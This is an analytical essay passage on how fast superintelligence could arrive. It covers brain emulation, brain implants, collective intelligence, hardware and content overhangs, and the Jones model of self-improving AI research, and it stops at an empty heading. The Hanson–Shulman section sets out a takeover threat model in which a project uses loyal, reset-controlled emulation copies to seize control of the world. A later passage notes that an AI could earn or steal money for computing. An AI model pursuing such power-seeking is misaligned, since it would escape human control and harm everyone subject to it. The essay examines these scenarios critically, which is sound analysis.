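Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a mouse brain would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory to run in real time. A single top AI chip could do the arithmetic but holds only 288 gigabytes. If human neurons need as much memory as mouse neurons, a model of a human brain would fill 4,500 to 9,000 chips. The largest AI data centres have far more chips than that, so hardware need not prevent a first emulation if simple models of neurons are good enough and the chips can exchange signals fast enough. At $3 per chip per hour, running the emulation would cost at least $13,000 an hour. That cost would have to fall about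 a hundredfold before the emulation could compete with a well-paid engineer.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that engineers would quickly make emulations several orders of magnitude more efficient by trying many shortcuts and checking that the emulated person stayed sane, but that further gains would soon become hard to find. He and Carl Shulman argued about what would happen after the early gains in blog posts from November 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints these posts alongside Hanson's wider dispute with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about self-improving AI.

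Yudkowsky objects that nobody could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without understanding how it works, and that anyone who understood it could also make it smarter. Hanson replies that the first emulation would probably contain much more detail than it needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap supports Hanson, because the first team may not yet know which details it can leave out. But removing detail stops helping once only the necessary details remain. Making the mind better could still be hard, since its makers may have copied it without understanding it.

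But they could speed it up and copy it. With enough hardware, an emulation that runs a thousand times as fast as a person could complete a four-year degree in a day and a half. Its owner could then make a thousand copies of it. These would be forms of speed and collective superintelligence, even if no copy were smarter than the person scanned.

### Hanson's competitive boom

Hanson predicts very fast economic growth without a single winner. Probably no one will fund an attempt with a one per cent chance of success while it costs a trillion dollars. When the cost falls below a billion, dozens of groups will try. Most will fail, and others will learn from their failures. Hanson doubts that the leader could be much more than a year ahead, because investors will invest heavily in rival projects after the first success and there are probably few workable methods.

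The leading project would want to sell emulated workers as soon as they cost less than human ones, because the revenue would be enormous. Regulators and customers might need months or years to accept emulated workers, and rivals would learn from leaks in the meantime. Eventually fast emulations would improve computer chips, software and the way they organise their own work. The economy would then settle into a much higher growth rate, as Hanson thinks it did after farming and industry arrived.

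This argument depends on information leaking to competitors. Hanson says humans got far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy human innovations. The first farmers and factory owners had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. Hanson expects emulations to be like factories in this respect, so a leading nation would dominate the world at most as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

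### Shulman's hard takeoff

Shulman thinks that the leader could use its emulations to pull away from everyone else. The argument starts when an emulated engineer becomes cheaper than a human one. The project no longer has to find and train experts, because it can copy the ones it has, and only computing hardware limits the size of its research staff. Shulman describes this with a simple model:

growth of knowledge = hardware × efficiency

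Knowledge is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving emulations. Efficiency is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it rises as knowledge grows. Shulman holds hardware fixed in the short run.

For example, suppose 2,000 people worked for ten years to reach this point, a total of 20,000 researcher-years. The project now gets enough hardware to run a million emulated researchers, who can do the same amount of work in about a week. If efficiency doubles each time knowledge doubles, the number of researchers doubles every five days.

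Suppose instead that returns diminish, so that knowledge has to quadruple before efficiency doubles. The number of researchers then takes 15 days to double, 29 to double again and 58 to double a third time. After a year the project has 26 times as many researchers as it started with, on the same hardware. If it had started with only 2,000 emulated researchers, the first doubling would have taken 20 years, so the result depends heavily on how much hardware the project can get.

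An emulation that costs about as much as a well-paid engineer, at $3 per chip per hour, uses about 45 chips. A million emulations would therefore use 45 million chips, probably more than the whole world has today. With hardware for 100,000 emulations, the first doubling would take about five months. Shulman expects a government to take over any successful project and give it a large share of the country's computers. A private firm might instead raise money secretly, for example by selling games and music its emulations made.

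The example also counts a million researchers working for a week as equal to 2,000 working for ten years. This is too generous, because some experiments can't start until others have finished. Running the emulations faster would help, since many of the experiments would run on a computer and would speed up too.

Hanson calls Shulman's argument a basic economic confusion. He says a project that keeps an emulated engineer for its own work gives up the rent someone else would have paid, so the engineer isn't really cheap. James Miller, an economist who also took part, adds that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow whatever it needed to catch up. Shulman replies that a rival with money still couldn't hire these engineers if the leader refused to rent them out. He thinks the leader would have good reason to refuse, because selling the technology would let others copy it.

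I think Shulman has the better of this exchange, but only for as long as the secret lasts.

In the example with diminishing returns, the leader's staff would grow 26-fold during a one-year lead. With a tenth of the hardware, it would grow only 3.5-fold, and a well-funded rival might still catch up.

### Would the copies cooperate?

A takeover would also require the emulations to work together. Shulman suggests that a project could scan a few skilled people who share its aims, test the loyalty of their copies, and regularly replace copies with earlier saved versions before their values drift. This could produce millions of experts with the same goals, which no company or government has ever had. Hanson doubts that copies would stay so united, since twins quarrel and political movements split. He also expects profit-seeking firms to choose people for their sanity and earning power, not their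 loyalty.

Shulman answers that Hanson's own scenario requires strong control over emulations. If anyone can copy workers, competition will push their wages down to the cost of running them. Shulman imagines millions of copies of Alice, a programmer, whose programming language goes out of use. Copies of Bob, who knows the new language, can outbid them for hardware, and the owners will shut the Alices down. The Alices would have strong reason to revolt, and other emulations who expected the same fate might join them. If owners can prevent such revolts, Shulman argues, a government could use the same methods to build an obedient workforce and take control of the world.

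Hanson replies that people in poor societies have often accepted early death and extreme inequality without a totalitarian government. Owners could also promise obsolete workers a retirement in a cheap, slow virtual world, or replace them gradually so that few lose their places at once. These methods require much less obedience than seizing power would, so Hanson's economy could work even if Shulman's takeover could not. But they don't rule out a takeover by a government that selects its emulations for loyalty from the start. Shulman claims to have a detailed model of how this could happen, but says explaining it would take several more posts.

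## Could brain implants or better-organised groups reach superintelligence?

Brain–computer interfaces can read from the brain, write to it, or both. To read, they use electrodes to pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons, and software called a decoder translates it into words or cursor movements. To write, they send small currents into the tissue through electrodes, as implants for Parkinson's disease do to relieve symptoms. Implants that restore speech read from the brain but don't write to it, according to the 2026 review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*.

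### What implants can do now

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) follows a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. He could no longer speak clearly. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting, and a language model finds the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000.

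Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He rated 53 per cent of his sentences completely correct straight away and another 26 per cent mostly correct, and fixed 13 per cent himself. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99 per cent of words right when he voiced them, at about 31 words a minute, and 96.5 per cent when he mouthed them silently, at about 50. An earlier implant with a vocabulary of the same size got almost a quarter of words wrong.

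Other teams decode attempted hand movements. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes two people who type by trying to move their fingers. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) reports that Neuralink has worked with more than 30 participants and now has permission to start a pivotal (later-stage) trial in the United States. Each Neuralink implant has over 1,000 electrodes, according to NIHR UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

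Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. Someone who picks the right target out of 1,024 once a second achieves 10 bits per second. Neuralink's record is 11.32, according to Antipov's *Рекорд мозга* ("Brain record", 2026). *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), from the enthusiasts' site Tesla North, gives the company's typing speed and the usual range for people using a mouse. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives the speeds for phone typing and conversation.

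| | Words a minute | Cursor, bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| One man with ALS (Card and colleagues) | 56 | 2.9 |
| Two people typing (Brown University) | up to 22 | – |
| Neuralink participants (Tesla North, Antipov) | up to 40 | up to 11.32 |
| People without paralysis (*Toward the Clinical Translation*, Tesla North) | 36 on a phone, 160 in conversation | 8–10 |

These results can transform the life of someone who can't move or speak. A healthy person would undergo brain surgery only to control a mouse slightly faster and to have a way of talking that is slower than speech. Bostrom lists infection, bleeding and cognitive decline among the risks. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) points out that more electrodes also mean more damage, since every thread of wire displaces brain tissue. The patent describes an alternative in which neurons grown outside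 the body are laid on the brain's surface and grow into it, but a patent is not evidence that the design works in people.

Decoders improve much faster than electrodes. Card's team switched to a better decoder partway through the study without operating again. Neuralink used 50,000 hours of recorded brain signals for its latest decoder, according to Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* ("The cursor has learned to 'teleport', faster than healthy people"). New electrodes need new surgery and long trials. The company Paradromics (2026) announced in September that its first participant could speak in real time through its implant, and it plans to follow her for six years.

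### Would a faster connection make anyone smarter?

Bostrom argues that sending data into the brain faster mostly wouldn't help, because the brain already takes in more than it can use. The retina can send nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. Working out what the information means is the slow part. To speed that up, an implant would have to improve almost the whole brain, and anyone who could build such a device could instead build a human-level AI, which wouldn't require surgery.

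Measurements of human performance support the first part of this argument. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that the researchers Zheng and Meister found that perception and behaviour stay below 50 bits per second across many kinds of task. The eye therefore delivers at least 200,000 times as much information as a person acts on, and doubling that input would leave the person about as clever as before. mdserruya's *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that bonobos get information in and out of their brains about as fast as people do, so the difference in intelligence must come from what happens in between.

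Output is much slower than input, but speeding it up may still save little time. Suppose someone thinks for ten hours about a report of 5,600 words and then dictates it at 56 words a minute, which takes 100 minutes. An implant that delivered the words instantly would cut the total time by only 14 per cent. The hardware may also be fast enough already. Paradromics reports that its device carried more than 200 bits per second in benchmark tests, several times what Zheng and Meister think people can use.

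Paradromics replies that such figures leave out much of what the brain does. Complex actions depend on constant feedback between the senses and the muscles, and an interface that joined this loop might need a high data rate. That is a good reason to build faster implants for controlling a robotic arm, but weaker evidence that they would improve reasoning.

Some people have a more ambitious expectation, that humans will merge with AI. The researcher Nuno Martins predicts that tiny robots in the brain will connect it to the cloud (Medical Xpress, 2019). This would give people instant access to all human knowledge and considerably raise their intelligence. But having access to knowledge is different from being able to reason with it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), imagines computers as smart as people that can look up far more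 facts, and says this would be very different from superintelligence.

A better argument for merging is that a close connection would let people consult a machine far more often. A chess player who needs five seconds to type a position into a program will check only a few moves. If an implant sent the position in a few milliseconds, the player could check hundreds. The player would do much better with the implant, but nearly all of the improvement would come from the program, which would play at least as well on its own.

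Linking brains directly would be harder still. Each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, so the pattern of activity that stands for "justice" in one person's brain means nothing in another's. Language solves this by giving people shared symbols. *SRG 4*, another guide from the 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises this as a reason to doubt that anyone could "download" knowledge from another mind. An interface that translated between brains in real time would need to understand both, and would probably itself be a human-level AI.

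An implant could produce gains by connecting parts of the brain to each other. tsvibt (2022), in *Prosthetic connectivity*, proposes placing electrodes at distant sites in the cortex and passing signals between them, to create connections that the brain lacks. Some evidence for this comes from rats. Bostrom describes an implant that recorded from one part of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and stimulated another part with a clean version of the signal for "left lever" or "right lever". The rats did better on a simple memory test with the implant than without it. But the implant had to distinguish only two memories, and Bostrom asks whether the method could cope with many more and whether the rats lost some flexibility in return. Nobody knows which extra connections would improve human reasoning.

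### Groups as minds

The EA Forum entry *collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's definition, under which a group must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. No company or government comes close to meeting it.

Groups have nevertheless become far more capable over history. Language and writing let people build on the work of others they have never met. Markets combine scattered knowledge into prices. When a harvest fails, the price of wheat rises and bakers on another continent use less of it, even if nobody tells them why. Scientists publish their work and criticise each other's, and the internet lets far more people take part. Bostrom suggests further improvements, such as prediction markets, where people bet on events and the odds serve as forecasts. The internet might also slowly accumulate better search tools and software agents until it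 formed some kind of unified intelligence, but he counts this as a version of the AI route.

Groups do best on work that splits into parts. A corporation can design every component of a smartphone at once or sell coffee in thousands of places, as *are corporations superintelligent* notes, but hiring more people doesn't make it think faster. In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee can react as quickly as a person guarding their own gum, but any thinking the company contributes was done when it wrote its rules and trained its staff, perhaps months or years earlier.

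To show what sheer numbers might achieve, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, about 700,000 of them would be alive there at once, and Bostrom thinks new ideas would appear very quickly. How quickly depends on how much each extra scientist adds. MegaEarth would make a million times as many discoveries as we do if discoveries rise in proportion to the number of scientists, but a thousand times as many if they rise with the square root of that number. Our own population can't grow a millionfold, and with square-root returns, ten times as many scientists would make only about three times as many discoveries.

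### Why more researchers don't give proportionally more discoveries

Coordination takes time. Suppose everyone in a team works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour a week with each colleague. A team of ten has 355 hours left for its own work. A team of 40 has 820 hours left, about half of its working time, and a team of 80 has 40, as much as one person working alone. Real organisations avoid this with managers and departments, so that most people never need to meet, but then the person who has an answer may not know who needs it.

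Science has a similar problem with attention. If every researcher writes two papers a year and reads 200, a field of 1,000 people produces 2,000 papers and each member reads a tenth of them. In a field of 10,000, each member reads a hundredth. Useful results are then easier to miss, and more people repeat work others have done. Competition also duplicates work. Phil Goetz, a commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, says several groups were racing to find the structure of DNA when Watson and Crick succeeded, and that others would have found it within months.

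Using four lists of important advances, Goetz estimates that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists grew by about the same factor, so the total number of advances hardly changed. On these figures, MegaEarth would discover no more than we do. Goetz blames poor organisation and thinks that fixing it would have effects similar to a fast singularity.

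These figures are unpublished, and the method probably exaggerates the decline. People who compile lists of great discoveries tend to choose a limited number from each period, so that number would stay fairly steady even if science sped up.

Other commenters think the easy discoveries have already been made, which would also fit the fall in research productivity that economists find across industries. One of them worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, required making a sheet, attaching a few wires and taking measurements. Later researchers had to stack several perfectly clean sheets, place wires precisely and then destroy the base underneath. The same commenter asks whether science would continue at its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. That seems very unlikely, so extra scientists must add something, even if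 it is much less than a proportional share.

If organisation is the problem, recalcitrance could be low, because an easy reform could let groups use much more of the ability they already have. If the remaining problems are harder, recalcitrance would be higher, because better-run groups would still face them. Both explanations are probably partly true, and as another commenter points out, the available evidence fits either.

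### Teams of people and AI

AI could reduce some of these difficulties. *Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a method in which AI agents link people in a live conversation, so that a group of almost any size can deliberate together. Older methods combine people's separate estimates, which works for forecasts but poorly for open-ended problems. Rosenberg, whose company sells the new method, says it overcomes this limitation. If so, it lets a group use more of what its members know, but it doesn't make any of them better at reasoning.

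A commenter on *SRG 4* goes further and argues that a team of people with steadily improving AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replies that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first agrees, but expects people to remain necessary for initiative and creativity. People can become less necessary as AI improves, though, as they have in chess. In the 2000s, good amateurs working with ordinary chess programs could beat both grandmasters and more powerful computers, but programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little.

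The same limit applies to a person with an implant. If people do half the work at their present speed and machines do the rest instantly, the work gets done twice as fast. For a hundredfold gain, people can do no more than a hundredth of it. This calculation leaves out that machines may also improve the quality of human decisions. But people still have to understand the advice they get, and neither an implant nor a better organisation makes them much quicker at that. Large gains on either route therefore depend on AI that can do almost all of the thinking, and a project with such an AI would have little need of an implant or a better-organised group.

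## Why was AI expected to be easier to improve than brains?

Bostrom expected AI to have low recalcitrance around human level for several reasons. Some come from the nature of software, which people can copy, edit and run on faster machines. Others depend on gains still being available when a capable system arrives, such as from a missing idea, idle computers or unread text. Yudkowsky, who argued for a rapid intelligence explosion before Bostrom's book appeared, gave another argument based on human evolution. These reasons are independent of one another, and some have held up much better than others.

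### Copying, editing and speed

Bostrom points out that a neuron can fire about 200 times a second, whereas an ordinary computer chip in 2014 ran at about 2 billion cycles a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than 120 metres a second, while optical links carry them at close to the speed of light. A computer can also be large enough to fill a warehouse, since it doesn't have to fit inside a skull.

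Programs are much easier to experiment on than brains because they can be copied and edited. A developer can change one copy of a program, run it beside the original, and delete it if it does worse. People who edit their own genes, as Pearce imagines, can't go back to an earlier version of themselves. A developer can also copy everything a program has learned as a file, whereas a human expert has to teach each student from the beginning.

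This is a good reason to think AI is easier to improve than a brain, but AI could still be hard to improve. Tax software, for example, has the same advantages and has never improved explosively.

### One missing insight

Bostrom argues that if programmers have everything they need for human-level AI except one idea, AI might leap from below human level to far above it when someone finds that idea, because the other parts are already in place.

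He also describes a system that has two ways of solving problems and uses whichever works better. Say its specialised techniques score 50 and gain one point a year, while its general reasoning scores only 5 but doubles every year. For three years, observers see the system's score rise only from 50 to 53. In the fourth year general reasoning reaches 80 and the system switches to it, and in the fifth the score is 160.

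Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, replies that such examples show how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high, but not why recalcitrance would be low. In the example above, the yearly doubling is an assumption. She accepts that one late insight could release a lot of capability, but says this seems to happen rarely on a large scale, and that the same argument could apply to any project.

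Hanson thinks progress hardly ever works this way. In his published debate with Yudkowsky, he gives the example of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a lead in such a general technology, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped the team much. Useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

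In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that innovation is mostly "lots of little things", with a few bigger ones, and that citations show no field in which a few papers account for most academic progress. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he considers a sudden takeoff by one small system unlikely for the same reason.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, answers that history has never tested what happens when a mind can use its gains to improve itself. Farming, science and computers made people more productive, but nobody could use the profits to buy a larger brain or faster neurons. The computer mouse did not make its inventor, Douglas Engelbart, any smarter, whereas an AI could use each gain to become better at finding the next one.

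If this reply is right, progress still requires many small insights, but AI could find them faster. Suppose the next large gain requires 5,000 small improvements. If the whole field finds 500 a year, that takes ten years. If AI systems found 50,000 a year, it would take about five weeks. Hanson's view therefore counts strongly against a leap from one clever idea, and less strongly against a fast takeoff in which AI does most of the research.

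### Idle computers and unread text

A hardware overhang exists if the world already has far more computing power than human-level software needs by the time programmers write it. They could then run the software much faster, or run thousands of copies, without waiting for new chips. Yudkowsky expected the overhang to be huge. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the predictions in the debate, he guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's.

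Yudkowsky also thinks an AI would have a strong incentive to use computers that already exist. An investment that gains 0.1 per cent an hour, reinvested every hour, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold at the end of the year. An AI that could rewrite its code or rent more machines would therefore have little reason to wait for a new chip factory.

Bostrom describes a similar "content overhang". People have written down much of what they know, so a machine that understood text as well as a person but read far faster might gain an enormous amount of knowledge within days of reaching human-level reasoning.

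Grace asks why a system that could read so fast wouldn't already have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read well. Similarly, a project that could improve its AI by buying cheap hardware would probably have done so long before the AI reached human level. Both overhangs are also one-off gains. Reading a library can make a system much more knowledgeable, but rereading it adds little.

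One participant in the same discussion suggests that weaker systems might be unable to read at all, so the ability to use the text could arrive suddenly. The participant admits that this sudden ability would itself need explaining. A human-level system could also earn or steal the money for more computers, which would help nine people in a basement much more than a government project that already has all the hardware it can use.

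Grace thinks that without the overhangs, Bostrom's case rests mostly on a huge increase in effort. She notes that interest in a technology often rises without any one project coming to rival the rest of the world, and that Bostrom doesn't estimate how much effort would increase or where the crossover lies.

### The distance from ordinary to brilliant

Yudkowsky suggests a scale of intelligence that starts with a rock at zero and passes through bacteria, spiders, lizards, mice and chimpanzees before it reaches people. All humans are close together on this scale, though most people picture one that runs only from a village idiot to Einstein. An AI that improved steadily might look stupid for decades and then pass the whole human range quickly.

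He also thinks intelligence can go well beyond the human level. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and our brains evolved for tasks such as making arrows and outwitting other people, not for writing software. It would be a strange coincidence if improvement became much harder just past the point evolution reached.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel agrees with both points. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), he expects the gap between a human-level machine and a world-transforming one to be well under the 16 years that the futurist Ray Kurzweil forecasts.

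Even if the range of human ability is narrow, AI can still take a long time to cross it. A chess program first beat a person in a tournament game in 1967, but Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion in a match until thirty years later. More effort could make such a crossing much faster. The narrow range is a reason not to expect AI to stop within it, but we can't use it to estimate how long a takeoff would last without knowing how fast AI is improving.

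### What evolution might tell us

Yudkowsky's main evidence that large gains could be easy to make is the history of the human brain. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from us. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, progress should have become very slow. Yudkowsky thinks brain sizes, tools and campfires show steady or slightly accelerating progress instead, though he admits this is hard to quantify.

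Our ancestors' brains grew by a fairly modest amount, to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same work with 19 per cent. If extra thinking had been of little use, evolution would have kept the energy saving and made brains smaller. Since brains grew, extra thinking must have remained worth the energy it used.

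Natural selection achieved this very inefficiently. A mutation that gives a 3 per cent reproductive advantage has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population, and if it does, it takes about 875 generations to reach everyone in a population of half a million. An engineer can adopt a good idea the same week. Yudkowsky argues that if steady pressure from such a crude process produced steady gains, an AI that used its own growing intelligence to improve itself should produce accelerating gains.

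This assumes that the pressure was steady. One of Grace's commenters thinks evolution searched less over time, because complex animals have smaller populations and longer generations, even though intelligence rose faster. The reply was that selection for intelligence may have become stronger, in which case the brain could have become harder to improve without any visible slowdown. Bostrom's example of capacity doubling every 18 months has the same weakness.

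Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably focused more and more on brains. He argues that this can't have hidden a steep rise in the difficulty of improving them, because mutations with very small benefits rarely spread. This reasonably limits how far the returns could have fallen, but some of the benefits may have come from competition between people. If everyone prefers the cleverest mate, someone with a slightly better brain can have many more children without being much better at science.

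The argument also assumes that humans gained their advantage over chimpanzees from better individual brains. Humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, but that could also be because there are billions of humans, who can talk and write. If most of our advantage comes from accumulating knowledge, our ancestors made a one-time gain when they became able to do so, and an AI trained on human writing starts with that gain. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be barely able to share knowledge compared with AIs, which could transfer complete skills to each other. He also gives the counterargument that going from no sharing to a little may help more than going from a little to a lot.

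Finally, the argument works only if roughly the same stages are hard for engineers as were hard for evolution. Yudkowsky would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach ours, because the two brains have so much in common. But AI hasn't gained abilities in the order that evolution produced them. Language models could write essays before any robot could run, climb and find food as well as a mouse. The time evolution took over each step is therefore a weak guide to which steps will be hard for engineers.

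### Can software improve without new data?

Natural selection tested every change in the real world, which a program that rewrites itself in a data centre can't do alone. Benthall turns this need for evidence into an objection to Bostrom. Nearly every intellectual task involves prediction, he argues, so if prediction is hard to improve, self-improvement can't run away. He describes an ideal predictor with Bayes' rule:

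P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

H is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(H), the prior, is how probable the hypothesis seemed before we saw the data. P(D | H) is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(D) is how probable the data are overall. The result, P(H | D), is how probable the hypothesis is once we have seen the data.

A predictor could calculate this more accurately or faster, start with a better prior, or get better data. Accuracy can't go beyond perfect, and hardware limits speed. Benthall also holds that a system can't intelligently improve its prior, because the prior is whatever it believes before it sees any evidence. Data has no such limit, but it has to come from outside the program.

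A coin example shows how much data can matter. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and both seem equally likely at first. After six heads in ten flips, a perfect reasoner should be 55 per cent confident that the coin is biased, and further thought cannot improve on that. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips, even a mediocre statistician can be almost certain that it is biased.

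But real programs are very far from Benthall's ideal. Children learn to talk from much less language than a language model needs, so better algorithms could probably get far more out of the same data. Developers can also do something close to improving the prior by trying many designs and keeping those that learn best. In chess, mathematics and some programming, software can generate its own problems and check its own answers. Benthall's limits are real, but AI could improve greatly before reaching them, and he doesn't estimate how far away they are.

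The objection is stronger for skills that people can't test on a computer. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that becoming good at solving problems requires a source of problems, and that the only source is slow, difficult contact with the real world. That seems wrong for mathematics but plausible for medicine or running a company, where the results of a decision may take years to appear.

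Goertzel similarly objects that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often discuss bad outcomes as if they had shown them to be likely, when their arguments show only that they are possible. He is criticising their fears about AI in general, but the criticism also fits the missing-insight argument. He also thinks they treat every AI as a machine for maximising a reward. He prefers a theory in which intelligence develops through close contact with a complex, changing environment. If he is right, an AI couldn't develop entirely in isolation, though he still expects superintelligence to follow human-level AI fairly soon.

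### What language models showed

Language models learned from the existing text, so Bostrom was right that it was a large untapped resource. But they did so before reaching human-level ability, much as Grace expected. Some of the fast progress of recent years therefore came from writing that took people centuries to produce, and later models can't get the same boost by training on it again.

Yudkowsky was right that machines would not learn by having people enter facts by hand. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project that takes this approach and now has about 25 million facts. Yudkowsky thought Cyc had almost no chance of working, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* calls him the clear winner on this point.

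The same review gives Hanson the better record on hardware. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that began the deep learning boom in 2012, used an old method, neural networks, but its developers ran them on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network within a week. Between 2012 and 2020 the computing power used for training doubled about every six months, a 65,000-fold increase. Developers were spending heavily to get more hardware, so there was no large stock of idle hardware for the right program to use. In 2013 Yudkowsky listed unprecedented spending on computers as one way an intelligence explosion could start, but he expected algorithms to matter much more.

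Algorithms did improve greatly. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, was an important insight, but the gains from it came over years of larger training runs and many smaller refinements. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes AI as "gradually but relentlessly" becoming more useful. This fits Hanson's view of innovation and the gradual takeoff that the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted. But people did most of the work in those years, so we can't tell from the record how fast progress would be after crossover. The same article notes that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion.

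Hanson was also right that improvements would spread. Yudkowsky expected AI designs to remain so different that one system could hardly use what another had learned. But most developers adopted the transformer, and improvements to it can help with speech, images and text. Developers can also combine two related models by averaging their weights. When improvements spread this easily, low recalcitrance helps the whole field, as Hanson also expected with emulations.

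Editing an AI has turned out to be less powerful than Bostrom and Yudkowsky hoped. A language model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called parameters, which nobody can read like ordinary code. Developers mostly change the model by training it further and testing the result. This is still much easier than changing a brain, and an AI can rewrite the ordinary software that trains its successor. But AIs are still far from understanding and redesigning their own thoughts.

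AI's speed advantage is also smaller than a comparison of neurons and chips suggests. Models write much faster than people, but not millions of times faster, because each fragment of a word takes many operations to process. By a common rule of thumb, a model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each fragment, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion.

Of AI's expected advantages, ease of copying has held up best, and it preserves part of the hardware overhang. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, three times as many as running the model. If a company trains a model on 15 trillion fragments in three months, the same chips could in principle process 45 trillion over the next three months. That is about as many words as eight million people would produce if they talked for eight hours every working day. The real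 number would be lower, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. The copies would also share the same weaknesses, and a million mediocre researchers might not find what one excellent researcher would. But a company that trained an excellent one could have a very large research staff almost immediately. Of the other routes, only whole brain emulation offers anything similar.

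## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade?

A company with a very large staff of AIs working as researchers would still run out of easy discoveries, as human scientists do. Its progress would speed up only if its staff grew fast enough to make up for the work getting harder. Economists have a standard model for comparing staff growth with the rising difficulty of research.

### The Jones model

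The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain technological progress in whole economies. Applied to AI, in the notation Ord uses apart from the constant, it is

dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much compute to reach the same performance. L is the number of researchers, dA/dt is how fast efficiency rises, and k is a constant that sets the units.

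The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress. Real teams repeat each other's work and spend time coordinating, so λ is usually lower. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.52 times as fast, and at λ = 0.3 only 1.23 times as fast.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed staff would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. At β = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency takes the same staff 1.32 times as long as the last. A fixed staff's progress fades whenever β is above 0, so a steady pace requires a growing staff. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the staff must grow by 59% each time efficiency doubles to keep that pace. Jones suggested that economies get their extra researchers from population growth, which better technology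 makes possible.

An AI company could get them from its own software, as in Shulman's model of emulated researchers. If AI does all the research, L = C × A, where C is the company's compute, so doubling efficiency doubles the staff on the same chips. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = k × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With λ = 0.6, a steady pace needs 1.59 times as many researchers per doubling and the company gets twice as many, so progress speeds up. With λ = 0.3, a steady pace needs 2.52 times as many. The company still only gets twice as many, so progress fades. In general, progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, or

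r = λ / β > 1

The ratio r measures the returns to research effort as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For example, r is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*).

In the model, an r above 1 leads to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI-made software improvements rapidly accelerate AI progress while the stock of hardware stays fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that r is probably above 1, though the data are poor.

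Here r always means the ratio λ/β, but Ord's paper uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both pass 1 when λ exceeds β, but they otherwise differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the ratio is 3 but the exponent is still 1.2. The exponent determines how much each doubling speeds up the next, so a higher ratio doesn't always mean faster acceleration.

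### Two worked cases

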